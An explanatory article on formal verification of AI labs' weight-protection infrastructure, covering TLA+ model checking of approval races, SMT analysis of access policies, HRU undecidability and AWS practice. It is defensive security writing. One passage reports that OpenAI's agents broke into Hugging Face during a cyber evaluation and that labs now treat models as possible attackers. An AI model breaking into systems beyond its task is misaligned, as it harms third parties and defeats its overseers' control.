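# Formal verification of security and access-control infrastructure for AI labs

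## What is there to verify at an AI lab, and what does verifying it mean?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Engineers have applied it for decades to processors and communication protocols, and more recently to operating systems, cryptographic code and the access rules of cloud platforms. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, run on the same kinds of components and use them to guard the files that hold what a model has learned.

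Most knowledge about such proofs comes from cloud providers, chip makers and operating-system researchers, and little comes from AI labs. The proofs cover only the infrastructure around a model: who can read a file, where a network packet can go, which code a chip will run. They don't show whether the model tells the truth or refuses a dangerous request. Proving how a neural network behaves is a separate and far less mature field.

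### The files and the path they take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) built its study of AI security around them because they combine in one object the results of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that make training expensive. RAND quotes training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for training, but needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The lab loses all control over how people use the stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, adds that a thief can also remove the safety training the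 lab added before release.

Weights suit formal treatment better than a lab's other secrets do, because an engineer can express "this file never leaves these machines" mathematically, and nobody knows how to do the same for an idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which is held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation.

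The path starts in a training cluster, where thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation) adjust the weights and write copies to storage. From there, copies go to research machines for further training or study, and to inference servers, which load the weights into accelerator memory and answer users' requests. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Weights can stay encrypted on disk, but ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so in each environment the weights are at some point unencrypted in a machine's memory. There may also be stray copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, and RAND points out that a less secure copy undoes the protection of an otherwise well-defended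 system.

### One request to read a weight file

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives a high-level description of the systems involved. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI wants to evaluate an unreleased model, and her evaluation job has to read the model's weights from storage.

When she logs in, Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, checks who she is and looks for anomalous logins. Every later decision relies on this check. An internal service called AccessManager then sends her request to the approvers listed in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that holds weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set period. Kubernetes, the software that schedules jobs across the cluster, applies its own role-based rules. Azure, the Microsoft cloud on which OpenAI built the system, authenticates and authorises access to the storage.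 The access policy therefore consists of at least three sets of rules, and a mistake in how they combine can matter as much as a mistake in any one of them.

Her job reaches the storage over a private link, not the public internet. OpenAI blocks traffic leaving the protected network (egress) unless its destination is on a short list of approved addresses. The job runs in a container, a packaged program that shares an operating system with others. Admission rules limit the privileges a container can have, and for higher-risk tasks OpenAI adds another layer of isolation with gVisor. Cloud machines usually also run on a hypervisor, the software that keeps several virtual machines apart on one computer, though OpenAI doesn't mention that layer in its description.

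A key service stores a lab's secrets, such as credentials and encryption keys. OpenAI uses one for credentials and limits by role who can retrieve them, though the post does not mention encrypting the weights themselves. RAND recommends that, from the second of its five security levels on, a lab encrypt stored weights with 256-bit strength and keep every key in a key management system.

The lowest layers are the chips and the firmware, the low-level software that starts a device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a cross-industry task force's draft for labs that expect attacks by major states, is the best guide to them. It calls for an accelerator that has its own identity and key storage, denies the host computer access to its memory, runs only signed code, and produces attestation, which is signed evidence of which software and firmware is running.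 Data would then arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator. Commercial chips do not meet these requirements. The draft notes that on NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the main processor, and that chip vendors do not count physical attacks among the threats they defend against.

OpenAI called its 2024 description a snapshot, and parts of it are now out of date. An undated OpenAI job notice asks for experience with Amazon's cloud and on-premises data centres as well as Azure. A larger change came after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports stronger sandboxes for code that models write, more isolation from the internet, and fewer shared services and standing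 privileges. OpenAI still uses the same kinds of component, but it now treats the software running inside them as a possible attacker. A filter that provably blocks an address blocks it for a misbehaving model as well as for a human spy, and this is the only way that infrastructure proofs bear on model behaviour.

How well the components must work depends on who is attacking. RAND's scale has five security levels:

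- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-level attackers.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. A year later, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were much lower. No lab had published its level, so this is an informed guess.

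### What a proof needs

A formal verification has three parts. The *model* describes the system mathematically, as its possible states and the steps between them or as the set of requests that a policy allows. The *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. The *proof*, or an exhaustive search in its place, shows that the model meets the specification in every case.

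Take an invented approval service, much simpler than AccessManager. Its state consists of the live grants and the open sessions. Four steps can change or use that state:

1. *Approve* creates a grant.
2. *Open* starts a session for someone who has a live grant.
3. *Read* returns the weight file to someone who has an open session.
4. *Expire* removes a grant.

The specification is that nobody reads the file without a live grant.

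A tester might confirm that the service refuses to open a session when there is no grant or when the grant has expired. Both tests pass, but the design is still broken, because a user can open a session while a grant is valid and keep reading through it after the grant expires. A sequence of steps like this one (approve, open, expire, read) is called a *counterexample*, and an exhaustive search would find it.

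The repair is to make *expire* close the sessions that depend on the grant. The proof that this works uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Here the invariant is that every open session has a live grant. It holds in the starting state because no sessions exist yet. If it holds before a step, it also holds afterward, because *approve* only adds a grant, *open* requires one, *read* changes nothing, and *expire* now removes the sessions along with the grant. By induction, the invariant holds however long the service runs and in whatever order people act. Since *read* requires an open session, the specification follows.

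Testing cannot cover every case. An access policy whose outcome depends on 60 yes-or-no facts has 2^60 possible inputs, about 10^18, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. A proof covers all of them at once. But tests run on the real system, while a proof is about a model that may differ from it. OpenAI's 2024 post reports red teams, who play the attacker, and a penetration test by an outside consultancy. These testers can find a forgotten server that no model includes.

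Writing the specification is often the hard part. RAND describes a program that returns one weight at a time, by its position in the file. One could prove that no single call returns the whole file, but the proof would be useless because anyone can run the program repeatedly until they have all the weights. OpenAI's 2026 post contains something closer to a usable specification. The company designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI presents this as a design aim and tests the boundaries with simulated attacks. A verifier would still have to define what counts as a compromise and which services are in scope.

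Every proof also has a *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. The proof above depends on the login system identifying the requester correctly, the clock triggering *expire* on time, and the storage server having no other access path. On Blackwell, the trusted computing base of any claim about accelerator memory includes the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues point to a research design, Ascend-CC, that removes the processor from it. With a smaller base, fewer components can fail unnoticed and make a correct proof irrelevant.

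### Four families of tools

*Model checking* explores the states a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a property. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there. Engineers often write the design in TLA+, a language for describing states and steps, before any code exists.

*SMT solving* determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. To check an access policy, an engineer writes a formula that is true when a request comes from outside the team and the policy allows it. Any solution the solver finds is a request the policy should deny. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the policy denies every request from outside the team.

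*Proof assistants* such as Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Rocq check every step of a proof that a person or another program has written. They can handle systems with no limit on size, and they can support *refinement*, a proof that the code can do only what an abstract specification allows. These proofs take a lot of labour to produce.

*Symbolic analysis of protocols* assumes that encryption is perfect, so that only someone with the right key can decrypt a message. It also assumes that the attacker controls the whole network and can intercept, replay and forge messages. Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin then check whether the attacker can ever learn a secret or impersonate someone else. They do not detect flaws in the encryption itself.

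The table pairs each component of the researcher's request with a property worth proving. The pairings are rules of thumb, and serious projects often combine families.

| Component | Property one would want to prove | Family that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | An attacker who controls the network cannot log in as a researcher | Symbolic protocol analysis |
| Approval service | No read without the required approvals and a live grant, in any order of events | Model checking |
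| Access policy | No identity outside a named group can read the weight store | SMT solving |
| Network filter | No route leads from the weight servers to an unapproved address | SMT solving |
| Hypervisor or container | Noninterference: what one workload does cannot change what another observes | Proof assistant |
| Key service | A key goes only to a machine whose attestation matches approved software | Symbolic protocol analysis; proof assistant for the cryptographic code |
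| Firmware | The device never runs code whose signature check failed | Model checking or proof assistant |
| Chip | The host can never read the accelerator's protected memory | Model checking of the circuit design |

The rows depend on one another. A theorem about the access policy gives little protection if the identity service can authenticate an attacker as a researcher, and a theorem about the hypervisor assumes that the chip enforces the memory boundaries the hypervisor sets.

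Some thefts break none of these properties. RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, five of which work through people, for example by bribery or extortion. If enough approvers take a bribe, someone can steal the weights even though the approval service works as specified. An outsider can also train an imitation without access to the weight file, by sending the public service many permitted questions and training on the answers. RAND calls this distillation and counts it among the attacks specific to AI.

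## How does model checking find a flaw in a design?

The approval service, with its *open*, *read* and *expire* steps, was small enough to check by hand. In real services, many people and machines act at once, and their steps can occur in too many orders for a person to list. A model checker, such as TLC for designs written in TLA+, works through those orders automatically.

Leslie Lamport, the creator of TLA+, explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that a *state* gives each variable of the system a value, a *step* is a pair of successive states, and a *behaviour* is a sequence of states that represents one possible history of the system. An engineer defines all the behaviours with two formulas. The initial condition describes how the system can start, and the next-state relation describes the steps it can take.

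### A two-person rule for releasing weights

Suppose a lab lets weights leave their protected store only when two people, A and B, have approved the release. The requester writes down which weights should go where and may edit the request once. Four variables describe the situation:

- `version` is the current version of the request, 1 or 2.
- `okA` and `okB` hold the version that each person last approved, or 0 if that person has approved nothing.
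- `released` holds the version that the service carried out, or 0 if it has released nothing.

In TLA+, without the header lines, the design looks like this:

```
VARIABLES version, okA, okB, released

Init == version = 1 /\ okA = 0 /\ okB = 0 /\ released = 0

ApproveA == /\ released = 0
            /\ okA' = version
            /\ UNCHANGED <<version, okB, released>>

ApproveB == /\ released = 0
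            /\ okB' = version
            /\ UNCHANGED <<version, okA, released>>

Edit     == /\ released = 0
            /\ version = 1
            /\ version' = 2
            /\ UNCHANGED <<okA, okB, released>>

Release  == /\ released = 0
            /\ okA # 0
            /\ okB # 0
            /\ released' = version
            /\ UNCHANGED <<version, okA, okB>>

Next == ApproveA \/ ApproveB \/ Edit \/ Release

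BothApproved == released # 0 => (okA = released /\ okB = released)
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `=>` means "implies" and `#` means "is not equal to". A variable with a prime mark, such as `okA'`, stands for its value after the step. `ApproveA` can happen only while nothing has gone out. It sets A's approval to the current version and leaves the other three variables unchanged. `Next` allows any step whose conditions hold, so the model covers every order of events without anyone listing them.

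`BothApproved` is the invariant that if the service has released a version, both people approved it. Every step requires `released = 0`, so no step can occur after a release. Without this requirement, A could approve version 2 after version 1 had been released, and the invariant would fail although nobody had done anything wrong.

The flaw is in `Release`, which checks that both people have approved something but not what they approved.

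### The search

In 1999, Yu, Manolios and Lamport introduced TLC as a debugging tool in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*. Engineers had already used it to find errors in a Compaq multiprocessor. By default, TLC searches breadth-first, according to the TLA+ Toolbox's *TLC Options Page*. Starting from the initial state, it computes every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable in two, and so on.

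In this design TLC finds three new states after one step, five more after two and another five after three. The invariant holds in all 14 states found so far, counting the initial one. On the fourth step TLC reaches a state that breaks it and prints the history that led there:

| Step | `version` | `okA` | `okB` | `released` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A approves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
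| B approves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The requester edits the request | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The service releases the weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A and B both approved version 1 of the request, for example a copy to an internal test cluster. The requester then changed the destination, which created version 2. Every condition in the release step was true, so the service released version 2 using the approvals for version 1.

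Breadth-first search checks all shorter histories before longer ones, so no shorter counterexample exists. Three other four-step histories break the rule, including one in which A approves before the edit and B approves after it.

The repair ties approvals to the current version. `Release` now requires `okA = version` and `okB = version`, so an old approval stops counting as soon as the request changes. TLC explores the 15 states that the repaired design can reach and finds no violation. (It also reports any state with no possible next step as a deadlock, so the engineer has to tell it that stopping after a release is intended.)

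Checking every reachable state proves that the invariant holds for this small model, but not for a request with three versions or a rule with five approvers. *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* (Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, 2002) recommends writing a proof when a checker cannot handle a large enough instance to give confidence. Here the proof is short. The repaired step releases a version only when both approvals equal it, and no later step changes any variable, so the invariant holds for any number of versions. Proofs for real protocols can be harder. Lamport and two colleagues worked for about seven months on proofs of two parts of one processor protocol's invariant, and stopped halfway through the second.

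### Too many states

One request has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations of values, so five independent requests have 54^5, or about 459 million. TLC visits only the reachable combinations. The repaired design has 15 of these per request, so five requests have 15^5, or 759,375, and ten have about 577 billion. This exponential growth in the number of states is called *state explosion*.

More computing power does little to increase the number of requests TLC can check. TLC can split its search across many machines, and its speed grows almost in proportion to their number. But each extra request multiplies the work by 15, so checking one more request in the same time takes about 15 times as many machines. When engineers checked a memory protocol for the Alpha EV7 processor, the largest instance they could handle had three processors, one line of cache memory and two data values. Lamport and colleagues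 report that this instance had about 12 million reachable states and that checking it at first took several days.

*Symmetry reduction* removes duplicate states. If all five requests follow the same rules, it doesn't matter which of them is waiting for B and which has gone out. *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (2024) describes the idea as treating two states as one when they differ only in the labels on interchangeable parts. For five requests, this cuts the 459 million combinations to about 4.6 million. The engineer has to declare the symmetry, and the parts must really be interchangeable. Swapping their labels must turn every permitted start into a permitted start and every permitted step into a permitted step, a condition that the discussion thread *Symmetry and Liveness* defines exactly. If B may approve only after A, the two are not interchangeable, and declaring them interchangeable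 could make the checker skip the state that contains the bug.

*Bounded checking* covers only part of a design's possible behavior, so it can miss flaws. The example is already bounded, because it allows only two versions. An engineer can also limit the number of steps, or let TLC follow random histories for as long as time allows. A limit of three steps would have missed the flaw in the release rule. A bug that Lamport and colleagues found in another Alpha protocol needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages to appear. They found it by writing a proof, and believed that any instance large enough to show the bug would have too many states to search exhaustively.

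*Abstraction* leaves things out of the model. The example replaces the text of the request with a number and assumes that whoever approves as A really is A. The largest saving comes from checking independent requests one at a time, with 15 states instead of 459 million combinations. This works only if the requests are independent. If the real service can attach an approval to the wrong request, a model with one request cannot represent that error.

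*TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* (2019) presents Apalache, a checker that translates a TLA+ design into formulas for an SMT solver instead of listing the states one by one. Apalache outperformed TLC on examples with large state spaces, but the engineer must still fix the number of requests and approvers in advance.

Even TLC's exhaustive search has a small chance of missing a state. To save memory, TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, and if two states share a fingerprint, it may skip one of them. For 459 million states, the chance that any two share a fingerprint is roughly 0.6 percent. TLC prints its own estimate of this chance after each run.

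### Steps that are too coarse

Abstraction can also remove the bug from the model. In October 2025, a flaw much like the stale approval brought down DynamoDB, a database service of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program writes plans that list the database's network addresses, and three copies of another program, the *enactor*, apply them. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place. One enactor passed this check and then fell far behind. Another installed a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one because the result of its check was out of date, and the clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use. That left the address record empty, and new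 connections failed for almost three hours.

Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, rebuilt the race in a small model whose invariant is that nobody deletes the plan in use. He started from a version that ChatGPT had translated from another modelling language. In that version, an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in a single uninterruptible step, so the race could not occur. When he split that step into three, the invariant failed.

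The two-person model has the same weakness. Its approve step reads the request and records the approval in a single step, but a real approver opens a page, reads it and clicks a minute later. If the requester changes the request to version 2 in between, and the service records approval of whichever version is current at the click, A approves version 2 without seeing it. The repaired release step accepts this approval, and `BothApproved` still holds. The model needs separate steps for viewing and approving, and a variable for what A saw, to expose the problem. The service can prevent it by recording approval of the version it displayed.

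A checked design would not necessarily have prevented the AWS outage. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk that the system had no formal model before the outage, according to an automatic transcript posted by Kazuya (*AWS re:Invent 2025*). The team later wrote one in TLA+ to validate its fix and found that the original design was correct, but the code no longer matched it.

### Safety and liveness

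`BothApproved` is a *safety* property, which means that it forbids something bad from ever happening. A service that never releases anything satisfies it perfectly. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that once both people have approved version 2, the service releases it. TLA+ can express this with an arrow that means "leads to":

```
(version = 2 /\ okA = 2 /\ okB = 2) ~> released = 2
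```

The repaired design doesn't satisfy this yet. Its next-state relation defines which steps may happen but doesn't require any of them, so the design permits a history in which both people approve and the service then sits idle forever. The engineer has to add a *fairness* condition, here that a release that stays possible must eventually occur. With that condition, the property holds. Adding the same condition for the approvals would be wrong, since A and B are free to refuse.

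Limiting the model to two versions hides another problem. If the requester could edit without limit, he could change the request each time both approvals came in, and the release might never stay possible long enough to happen. This would let him block a release but not steal anything, so labs that want to protect weights should put safety properties first. Lamport argues for the same order more generally, on the grounds that errors in which a system does something wrong are more numerous and harder to find than errors in which it fails to act, and that engineers often leave fairness out of their models.

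"Eventually" is also weak as a security requirement. A system can satisfy "revoked credentials eventually stop working" even if a stolen credential keeps working for a year after the lab revokes it. A useful requirement sets a deadline, such as five minutes, which makes it a safety property and means the model needs a clock.

### Design checking at Amazon

The best-known industrial evidence comes from AWS, which is not an AI lab but provides the kind of services labs use to store data and run jobs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers there used TLA+ on ten large systems, and gives figures for six components of four of those systems. PlusCal, which appears in the table, is a language that looks more like ordinary program code and is automatically translated into TLA+.

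| System | Component | Length of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | Three bugs, with traces of up to 35 steps |
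| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | One bug; verified an aggressive optimisation |

Tim Rath designed how DynamoDB copies data between data centres and recovers from failures. He tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and ran it under heavy load for long periods. He also wrote detailed informal proofs, which helped him find several bugs in early versions. Then he learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines with eight cores each, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other work, could lose data. The shortest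 sequence that showed the bug had 35 steps.

Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. Triggering it took a sequence of 35 steps, but Newcombe and colleagues point out that AWS engineers had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in practice. S3 alone was handling over a million requests per second at busy times, so even very unlikely sequences could occur. Such sequences matter more in security, because an attacker who knows one can try to bring it about.

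Checking a fix can be as valuable as finding the bug. Bogdan Munteanu, an engineer on S3, modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to find. TLC found it in seconds. He then modelled the fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, and TLC found another sequence of steps in which the problem still occurred. A second fix passed the check.

This evidence is limited because the article comes from the engineers who were promoting TLA+ inside the company. Nobody spent the same weeks on extra testing for comparison, so Rath's belief that more conventional work wouldn't have found the bug is an expert's judgement. But the bugs were real, and they were in systems that good engineers had already reviewed. Two engineers also modelled the same algorithm independently, in different styles, and found the same flaw, so the result didn't depend on one person's way of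 writing the model.

### From TLA+ to P

In 2015 the AWS engineers wrote that colleagues at every level had learned TLA+ and got useful results within two or three weeks. But Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, report that many engineers struggled with the language once its use spread beyond the first teams, because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the early users were volunteers. Despite these difficulties, AWS engineers (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repositories.

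AWS's answer was P, a language it has developed since 2019. An engineer writes a P model as a set of *state machines*, small programs that each have their own state and react to messages from the others. In P, the requester, the two approvers and the release service would be four machines. An approval would be a message, which could still be in transit when the edit arrived. A modeller would therefore find the gap between viewing and approving almost without looking for it, whereas the TLA+ model above does not show it.

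The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that anyone who reads a file after a write sees the new contents. The change altered the protocols of the index that tracks every stored object, and the team used P's checker to eliminate several design bugs early on. Engineers working on Aurora, an AWS database, modelled its procedure for committing a transaction in both P and TLA+. They found a way to reduce a commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without losing any safety property. Model checking survived at AWS in large part because it helps engineers make systems faster, since teams are willing to make risky optimisations when they can check them.

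Like TLC, P at first searched only the configurations an engineer had set up. Version 3.0 added a verifier meant to prove a design correct in all scenarios, according to the P project's announcement. AWS has also added P-based checks of the logs of running systems. It relies heavily on methods that don't prove correctness, such as running a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing of every message.

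Model checking almost never catches failures in which a system follows its design but is too overloaded to make progress. During the October 2025 outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its *leases*, the time-limited claims it holds on each machine. When the database came back, the system tried to renew all of them at once. This took so long that leases timed out before the work could finish, which added more work to the queue. Each step followed the design, but the system made no progress until engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to predict such behaviour from a model. Brooker and Desai now use simulations that estimate load and delay, and they describe the tools as still at an early stage.

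### Mechanisms of this shape at an AI lab

Model checking suits mechanisms in which several parties act in an unpredictable order and some orders are unsafe. Much of the infrastructure around an AI lab's model weights fits this description.

Multi-party approval is the closest match. A model of OpenAI's AccessManager would add expiry and withdrawal of approvals to the example above. The modeler would first have to find out whether a request can change after the first approval, and would also have to decide whether to include an attacker who controls one approver's account. TLC has no built-in attacker, so the model must include the attacker's possible actions as ordinary steps.

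In credential revocation, the risk comes from caching. Suppose a storage server checks that a credential is valid and caches the result for a few minutes to save time. If an administrator revokes the credential during those minutes, the server continues to accept it. This violates the invariant "no read starts after revocation", so the lab must either stop caching the results or accept a weaker invariant that allows reads for a limited time after revocation.

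Key rotation replaces an old encryption key with a new one and destroys the old one. Suppose a training job fetches the old key before the rotation and then stalls. The rotation service re-encrypts every file it can find and destroys the old key. The job then resumes and writes a checkpoint encrypted with a key that no longer exists. The AWS clean-up similarly deleted a plan that had just come back into use. The checkpoint violates the safety property that every stored file has a surviving key. The design also needs a liveness property, that eventually no file depends on the old key, because otherwise a service that never destroys anything would pass.

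Job scheduling has the same gap between a check and an action. The scheduler confirms that a machine is cleared to hold weights and free of other users' jobs, then places a job that needs the weights a moment later. If another copy of the scheduler assigns an uncleared outside job to that machine in the meantime, the machine ends up running both. A useful invariant is that no machine holds weights and an uncleared job at the same time. A model with two schedulers, two machines and two jobs would be enough to find this race, and is small enough for TLC to search completely.

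## Can a lab prove who is able to read the weights?

A lab can prove who may read the weights through a single request, usually in a fraction of a second. This is a simpler problem than checking orders of events, as model checking does, because a system consults an access policy one request at a time to decide whether a given person may take a given action on a given file. The proof gets harder when people combine several permitted requests.

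### Turning a policy into a formula

Suppose a lab writes its storage rules in an invented language:

```
allow  researchers  read, copy   models/*
allow  everyone     read, write  shared/*
deny   uncleared    read         models/frontier/*
```

Researchers may read and copy anything under `models/`. All staff may read and write in `shared/`. Staff without clearance, including some researchers, may not read the frontier models. The system denies any request that no rule allows, and a deny rule overrides every allow rule. To copy a file, a person needs copy permission on the original and write permission on the destination.

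Let R mean that the person is a researcher and U that the person is uncleared. Let *a* be the action and *f* the path of the file. Each rule becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests it matches:

```
A1 = R and (a = read or a = copy) and f starts with "models/"
A2 = (a = read or a = write) and f starts with "shared/"
D1 = U and a = read and f starts with "models/frontier/"
```

Allowed = (A1 or A2) and not D1
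```

The lab wants to prove that no uncleared person can read a frontier file. An engineer gives an SMT solver the opposite claim, that such a request exists:

```
U and a = read and f starts with "models/frontier/" and Allowed
```

No values of R, U, *a* and *f* make this formula true, because its first three conditions together are D1, and `Allowed` requires D1 to be false. The solver therefore reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This result covers every combination of group memberships and every possible file name, including names not yet used.

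To reach such answers, one part of the solver treats each basic condition as a switch that is on or off, and searches for a setting of the switches that makes the whole formula true. Other parts, which handle text, numbers or network addresses, check whether any actual values could produce that setting. For example, the switches for "*f* starts with `models/frontier/`" and "*f* starts with `shared/`" cannot both be on, because no text starts with both. The solver records each conflict and continues until it finds suitable values or rules out every setting.

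If the deny rule had covered only `models/frontier/*.bin`, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as an uncleared researcher reading `models/frontier/a`.

### Copying first and reading later

The proof is correct, but an uncleared researcher can still read the frontier weights by copying `models/frontier/w` to `shared/w`, which anyone may read. Rule A1 allows the copy, A2 lets her write to the open folder, and D1 doesn't apply because her action is a copy.

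Even if the policy also denies copying to uncleared staff, they can still read frontier files that someone else copies. The solver can confirm that no uncleared person may copy a frontier file, but a cleared colleague can still copy one to `shared/`, by mistake or as a favour, and uncleared staff can read it there. Analysing only an uncleared person's requests would miss this, because the cleared colleague makes the first request.

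The lab ultimately wants to ensure that no file outside `models/frontier/` ever contains frontier weights. This is an invariant, and checking it requires a model with states and steps. Forbidding everyone to copy files out of that folder stops copy operations from breaking the invariant. But a cleared person can still read the weights into a program and save them under a new name in `shared/`, because the storage system treats this as an ordinary write. To keep the invariant, the lab has to trust cleared people not to do this or control the machines on which they read the files.

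### How hard the question about sequences can get

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, put the question about sequences in a general form. They described a system by a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain rights are present and then performs a fixed list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Sharing a file, for instance, looks like this:

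```
share(a, b, file):
    if a has "own" on file
    then enter "read" into the cell for b and file
```

The *safety question* is whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given access matrix, can enter a particular right into a cell that did not contain it. An analyst should first remove the subjects whom the owner trusts from the matrix. Otherwise the answer is almost always yes, since any owner can share a file.

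The model can represent the copying trick. Harrison and colleagues describe an indirect read as a command that gives a subject the read right and immediately takes it away. The matrix ends up unchanged, but the definition still counts this as a leak because data could have passed to another file in between. Written this way, the copy command leaks the read right on frontier files to an uncleared researcher. But whoever writes the command has to realise that copying a file involves reading it, and the invented policy's author did not.

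Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They showed how to build a protection system that imitates any given Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each tape cell in use becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One extra right marks where the machine is reading and which internal state it is in.
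- Each rule of the machine becomes a command. If the rule for state *q* and symbol X is to write Y, move left and enter state *p*, the command tests for *q* and X, deletes both, enters Y in the same place and enters *p* one cell to the left.
- When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can apply at any time, so the protection system simulates the machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether that happens, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. Even for some fixed set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

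This doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system, as Harrison and colleagues stress. Several restrictions also make the question decidable. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, mentions a specific system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, from the same year, whose safety an algorithm can decide very quickly. Forbidding deletion does not make the question decidable, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides.

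| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything | No |
| Each performs only one operation | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete |
| They never create subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Those of Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

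Every known method for solving NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The one-operation restriction is also too strict for real systems, because creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations.

The proof for that restricted case wrongly assumed that an analyst can ignore commands that delete rights, and several textbooks repeated the error. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, shows that the assumption is false and gives a corrected proof of the same result. Deletions matter because the 1976 definition of a leak compares a cell with its contents immediately before each operation. By that definition, removing someone's access and later restoring it is a leak. OpenAI's access grants expire unless someone renews them, so every renewal after a lapse would count as a leak. Tripunitara and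 Li prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which is also undecidable in general.

A lab can avoid the worst of this by fixing the number of accounts, roles and files in its model, or by overestimating what people can do. To overestimate, a program starts with everyone's current permissions and repeatedly adds every permission that any available step could give, never removing one, until nothing new appears. If the model doesn't allow new accounts or files, this process must stop, and for a fixed set of commands it stops reasonably fast. The method suits the question that Tripunitara and Li prefer, whether someone can gain a right they lacked at the start. Commands in the 1976 model test only whether rights are present, so ignoring deletions can produce false alarms but cannot hide such a gain. It can hide a leak in the 1976 sense, in which someone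 loses a right and later regains it. The overestimate is more useful when few permissions let people change other permissions, which is a good reason for a lab to keep those permissions rare.

### Zelkova: one request at a time, for real policies

Amazon's cloud customers write their access rules in the language of AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), and Amazon built a tool called Zelkova to analyse them. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, explains that Zelkova translates these policies into formulas much like the ones above. Its basic operation checks whether one policy allows everything that another allows.

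A customer can therefore state a property as a second policy that sets an outer limit. Suppose a lab wants its weight files to be readable only from its training network. The second policy would allow reads from that network and all other actions from anywhere. If Zelkova shows that the real policy allows nothing beyond this limit, the property holds.

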